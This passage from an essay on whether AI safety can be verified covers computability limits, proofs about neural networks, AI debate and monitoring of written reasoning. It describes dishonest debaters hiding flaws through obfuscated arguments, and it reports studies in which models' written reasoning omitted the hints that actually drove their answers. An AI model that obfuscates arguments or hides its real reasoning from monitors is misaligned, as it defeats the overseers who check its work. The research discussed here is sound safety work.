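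Training has since weakened the second step too. In a passage that Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith say that people could not even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Developers trained language models on text anyway, using a program that measures how badly the model predicts the next word, changes each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a huge number of times. The procedure needs a measure of error but no theory of conversation. It produces a mathematical model of language that works well, although nobody can explain most of it.

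Landgrebe and Smith can still argue that language models lack general intelligence, though that remains disputed. Rapaport himself wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT only seemed to understand, and he expected neural networks would have to be combined with other methods. But the success of training shows that engineers can sometimes build a machine that has an ability before they understand that ability.

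### What Rice's theorem rules out

Several writers have used Rice's theorem to argue that people cannot check whether an AI is safe. The theorem implies that, if some programs behave safely and others don't, no single program can correctly tell which is which in every case.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out that the theorem concerns only what programs do, not how they are built. For example, anyone can check whether a Turing machine has at most 100 states by counting them.

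*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies the same reasoning to harm. Suppose someone had a checker that could tell whether running any given program would harm people. For any program T that has no contact with the outside world, one could write a second program that runs T and then does something harmful. The second program causes harm only if T stops. The checker could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

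This proof rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every program, but it allows one that sometimes answers "don't know". For example, a checker could approve only programs with no instruction that affects anything outside the computer, and answer "don't know" about the rest. It would never approve a harmful program of the kind in the proof, but it would also fail to approve many harmless ones. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches the related result that, beyond some level of complexity, any fixed formal verifier will fail to certify some cases that comply with the rules. A company can accept this limit if its verifier can certify the programs it wants to release.

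An example from Alfonseca and colleagues shows how much people can do despite such theorems. It is a contest among Turing machines with a fixed number of states, which start on a blank tape and must eventually stop. No general method can identify the winners. When they wrote, the best known five-state machine ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody knew whether about 40 others ever stopped. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining case and proved that no five-state machine that stops runs longer. The proof-checking program Coq verified the result.

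### Designing programs that people can prove things about

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) reply that Rice's theorem is a problem only for someone who has to check arbitrary programs. Designers can instead start with parts they have proved safe and combine them in ways that keep the whole program safe. For example, halving a number between 0 and 100 gives a number in that range, and so does averaging two such numbers or choosing the larger. Any program built only from these three operations will therefore stay in the range, so one short proof covers infinitely many programs.

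Melo and colleagues also note that an ordinary neural network always stops, because it performs a fixed number of steps. If its input has L bits, someone could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs. This is hopeless in practice even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, because there are 2⁷⁸⁴ of them, or about 10²³⁶.

A simpler method is to filter the network's output. A second program, the judge, examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. A chess program can use a judge to guarantee that it never makes an illegal move, even if its programmer cannot predict or explain its moves. This judge is easy to write because the rules of chess are exact. Nobody knows how to write one that recognises every harmful piece of advice, and Melo and colleagues accept that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

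An AI agent, which acts repeatedly towards a goal, can run forever even if each use of its network stops, because it can keep calling the network. Checking one output at a time also does little to show what a long series of actions will do. Melo and colleagues would therefore force the agent to stop after a set number of steps, though they accept that this would limit what it could do.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that the guarantee may not last. He proves that no program can tell, for every self-rewriting AI now certified as safe, whether it will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can have a permanent certificate.

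Gumbau Mezquita's result does not prevent people from checking each new version of an AI before they use it, and he accepts that they can verify a fixed system at a given moment. They could also forbid any change without a proof of safety, though he considers this a sacrifice of generality. The sacrifice would be large for an AI that learned continuously from its users, but smaller for a model that its developers update every few months.

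Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem is not an obstacle to proving that a program is safe, either. The theorem concerns proofs about how a program answers halting questions, and a safety proof need not include such proofs.

Yampolskiy (2016) makes a different argument in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* that applies even to systems that don't change. If a program verifies an AI, someone has to verify that program, then whatever verified it, and so on. The chain usually ends with a person, whose brain nobody can verify. He concludes that people can become more and more confident in a result but never completely certain.

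This is true, but it applies equally to bridges and the four colour theorem. No check gives absolute certainty, but people might still be confident enough to use a particular AI. Yampolskiy also proposes that the more capable a system is, the less anyone can predict, control or verify it. That may be a reasonable expectation, but he doesn't derive it from the endless chain of verifiers.

### How far proofs about real networks reach

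Some proofs about neural networks use ranges of values. Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. One neuron computes x − y and the other computes y − x, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. The network adds the two outputs. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so the total cannot exceed 2.

This proof is valid but weak, because the two neurons are never active together. Treating the cases "x is at least y" and "y is greater than x" separately proves that the total never exceeds 1. In general, better proofs need more cases. With 300 such neurons, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a verification program must rule out most of them without examining each one.

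In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had about 13,000 weights and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. The researchers proved, for example, that a network would advise a sharp right turn whenever another aircraft was close and approaching from the left. Each proof covers every input in a stated range, which no set of tests could do. They also found a case in which a network broke one of the rules they checked.

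GPT-3 has more than 13 million times as many weights as one of those networks. It is also harder to write rules for its outputs, because no formula defines a harmful sentence the way one defines a right turn.

Understanding a network better can make proofs about it shorter. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for 151 small networks, built like language models and trained to find the largest number in a list. They could always get a proof by running a network on every possible input. They wrote shorter proofs by using explanations of how the network worked, and more faithful explanations supported stronger guarantees.

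### Proofs about the world outside the computer

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a way to extend proofs to an AI's effects on the world. They would give each AI system a model of the world it acts in, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a numerical bound on the risk. People would not need to understand the AI itself if the verifier checked its plans against the model.

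Critics such as Andrew Dickson object that any such proof is about a model of the world and may not hold for the world itself. For example, nobody has a model of the human body good enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argued more generally, in a 1985 article that both Rapaport and Yampolskiy quote, that a model has to leave things out to be usable, so a program "proven correct" may still not do what people want. His article describes how an American radar system in Greenland reported a missile attack in 1960 when the moon rose over Norway. A proof that the system followed its specification would not have helped, because the designers had not allowed for the moon.

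Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that building the world model is a major challenge, and suggest that AI could help. Their approach is most promising where people already have good models, as they do for computer chips and electrical circuits. It is least useful for an AI that talks to millions of people, because a model of its effects would need to include a model of those people.

### Why a proof can be easier to check than to find

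People can often check work that they could not have produced. For example, someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 can divide it by each prime number in turn and will succeed on the 23rd attempt, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes only one multiplication. For much larger numbers, the fastest known methods of finding the factors would take longer than anyone can wait, but a computer can still check an answer almost instantly.

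Proofs are also easier to check than to find. A mathematician may need years to find one, but a proof-checking program only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. This weakens Gumbau Mezquita's claim that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI. If the AI has to supply a proof, the supervisor can be a simple program that checks it without any information about how the AI found it.

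On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it has not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a proof-checking system. Mathematicians can rely on those results without understanding the model, as long as the formal statement matches the result in the manuscript. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. An expert who checked one manuscript a week by hand would need about 14 years to check all 722.

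Programmers have a similar problem. He and colleagues reported in July 2026 that AI now writes code faster than people can review it. A program can come with a proof that it is correct, but only if someone has stated exactly what it should do, and most software has no such statement. No formal test exists for whether a business plan is wise or a summary is fair.

### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate as a way to check such work. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which has won. The person doesn't have to understand the whole subject, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to a point that is easy to settle.

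*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI writes a large change to a program, and a second AI says that one function gives the wrong result. The first goes through the function step by step, and the second challenges a step that uses a library of ready-made code. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed, which a person can look up without reading the rest of the code.

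In a debate, an opponent who has seen everything chooses which part the judge should examine. This works only if the opponent can find the mistake.

A dishonest debater can make that impossible. Suppose a debater, Alice, claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. Any number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, so she divides those numbers into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false.

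Her opponent, Bob, can find out that she is wrong without finding a factor. For example, if 15 were prime, dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 would leave a remainder of 1. But 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so Bob knows that 15 is not prime without having to find its factors, 3 and 5. Refined versions of the test work quickly even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

Bob therefore knows that one of Alice's claims is false but doesn't know which one. If he guesses, he has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the right range. Alice then divides that range into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again. After five rounds, the chance that he has guessed correctly every time is one in 100,000. Alice may not know where the factor is either. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

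### An opponent who gives probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Bob estimate how likely each claim is to be true, instead of finding the false claim. Alice must choose an estimate she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. She earns more if she is right about the direction and the error is large.

In the example, Bob says that each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor, and that exactly one range contains a factor. His estimates therefore imply that the number is not prime. Alice cannot find the factor, so she will probably choose a range without one. In that case the correct figure is 100 per cent, and Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she divides that range into ten, he gives each part a 99 per cent chance and the error falls to one point, so she gains very little from hiding a flaw that she cannot find herself.

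Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this in general with not much more computing power than Alice. But his estimated workload grows about eightfold with each claim added to a round. With ten claims, this growth alone multiplies his work by about a billion, so the debaters would have to split each argument into just a few parts at a time.

Bob could also abuse his new role by giving low probabilities to the steps of a sound argument. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. (The Greek letters are rho and epsilon.)

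Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before they lost their majority. If each study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4 per cent, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps, every step has to be right. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and no two are ever wrong together, the proof is certain to contain a mistake, so ρ is 100.

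An honest Alice's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels in the debate. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug studies and 1/100,000,000 for the proof. The method therefore suits conclusions supported by many separate pieces of evidence better than conclusions that depend on long chains of reasoning. If all the available arguments for a true claim are unstable, the debate may reject it, but Bob can still win on average against false claims.

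The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the paper's six authors found the error and fixed it in a July 2026 version. The theorem assumes that people judge the final small claims correctly, an assumption that only experiments can test.

### How well do judges do?

Most experiments on debate give the debaters a text that the judge cannot read. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about short stories. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 per cent after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

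In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. The table shows how often judges were right with and without a debate.

| Judge | Without a debate | After a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 88% |
| Weaker language models | 48% | 76% |

These are large improvements, although people still got about one question in eight wrong. The debaters could also quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Such quotations help much less if the judge has the same information as the debaters but cannot follow the reasoning.

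Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2024 with weaker models judging stronger ones. Debate worked better than a single adviser on every kind of task. But it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge could see everything. Those tasks are closer to the problem of checking an AI that reasons better than people do. The debaters in the 2023 study were people, and the AI debaters of 2024 were much weaker than the systems of 2026, so these experiments show little about how persuasive a dishonest AI debater could be now.

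### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers can read it, or have another model read it, and look for signs of a mistake or a harmful plan. This is much easier than interpreting activations, but it works only if the text reflects what the model is doing.

Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 with a method similar to Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent of the time, so someone reading the reasoning would usually have missed the real cause of the answer.

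A model's written reasoning can be more reliable when a task is too hard to do without it, because the model then has to use what it writes. But developers cannot count on that reasoning always being readable. OpenAI reported in 2026 that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. A check that worked on one model may therefore be weaker on the next, so developers have to retest the check as well as test the new model.

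### Wait, proceed on tests, or restrict what people build?

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of more powerful AI, partly because nobody understands what training produces. Governments that wait for understanding would have to decide how much is enough. Full understanding might never come, since large models may have no explanation short enough for people to follow. It would be more practical to require developers to explain particular behaviour, such as why a model refuses to help with a weapon and when it would stop refusing.

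Most AI companies rely on tests. Rapaport supports a version of this for self-driving cars, which he thinks should have fewer serious accidents than human drivers but need not be perfect. Computational reliabilism offers a similar justification for relying on results without understanding them. Relying on tests is reasonable when failures are survivable and happen often enough to count. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a company would need to run about three million tests that resemble real use without a failure.

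In September 2026, OpenAI called for the stricter step of writing safety cases before frontier training runs, which produce the most capable new models. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Operators of nuclear plants and railways already write them. The argument can combine tests, proofs and partial explanations, and critics can challenge its specific claims.

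A safety case written before training has to rely on forecasts of what the model will be able to do, because there is no model to test yet, and experts have often underestimated progress. The safety case can be firmer about the precautions around the model, such as who can use it and what it can connect to, because people design those themselves.

Other researchers would restrict the kinds of AI that people build. Melo and colleagues want designs that guarantee safety from the start, and Dalrymple and colleagues want AI that acts only within a model of the world that people can check. In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals of its own. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restricted programs could help with problems such as epidemics and poverty. The mathematical manuscripts are some evidence against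 this view, because an AI that only writes proofs for a simple program to check could still be very useful. But a company that accepts such limits may lose customers to one that sells agents able to do almost anything, so both companies would probably need to be bound by an agreement.
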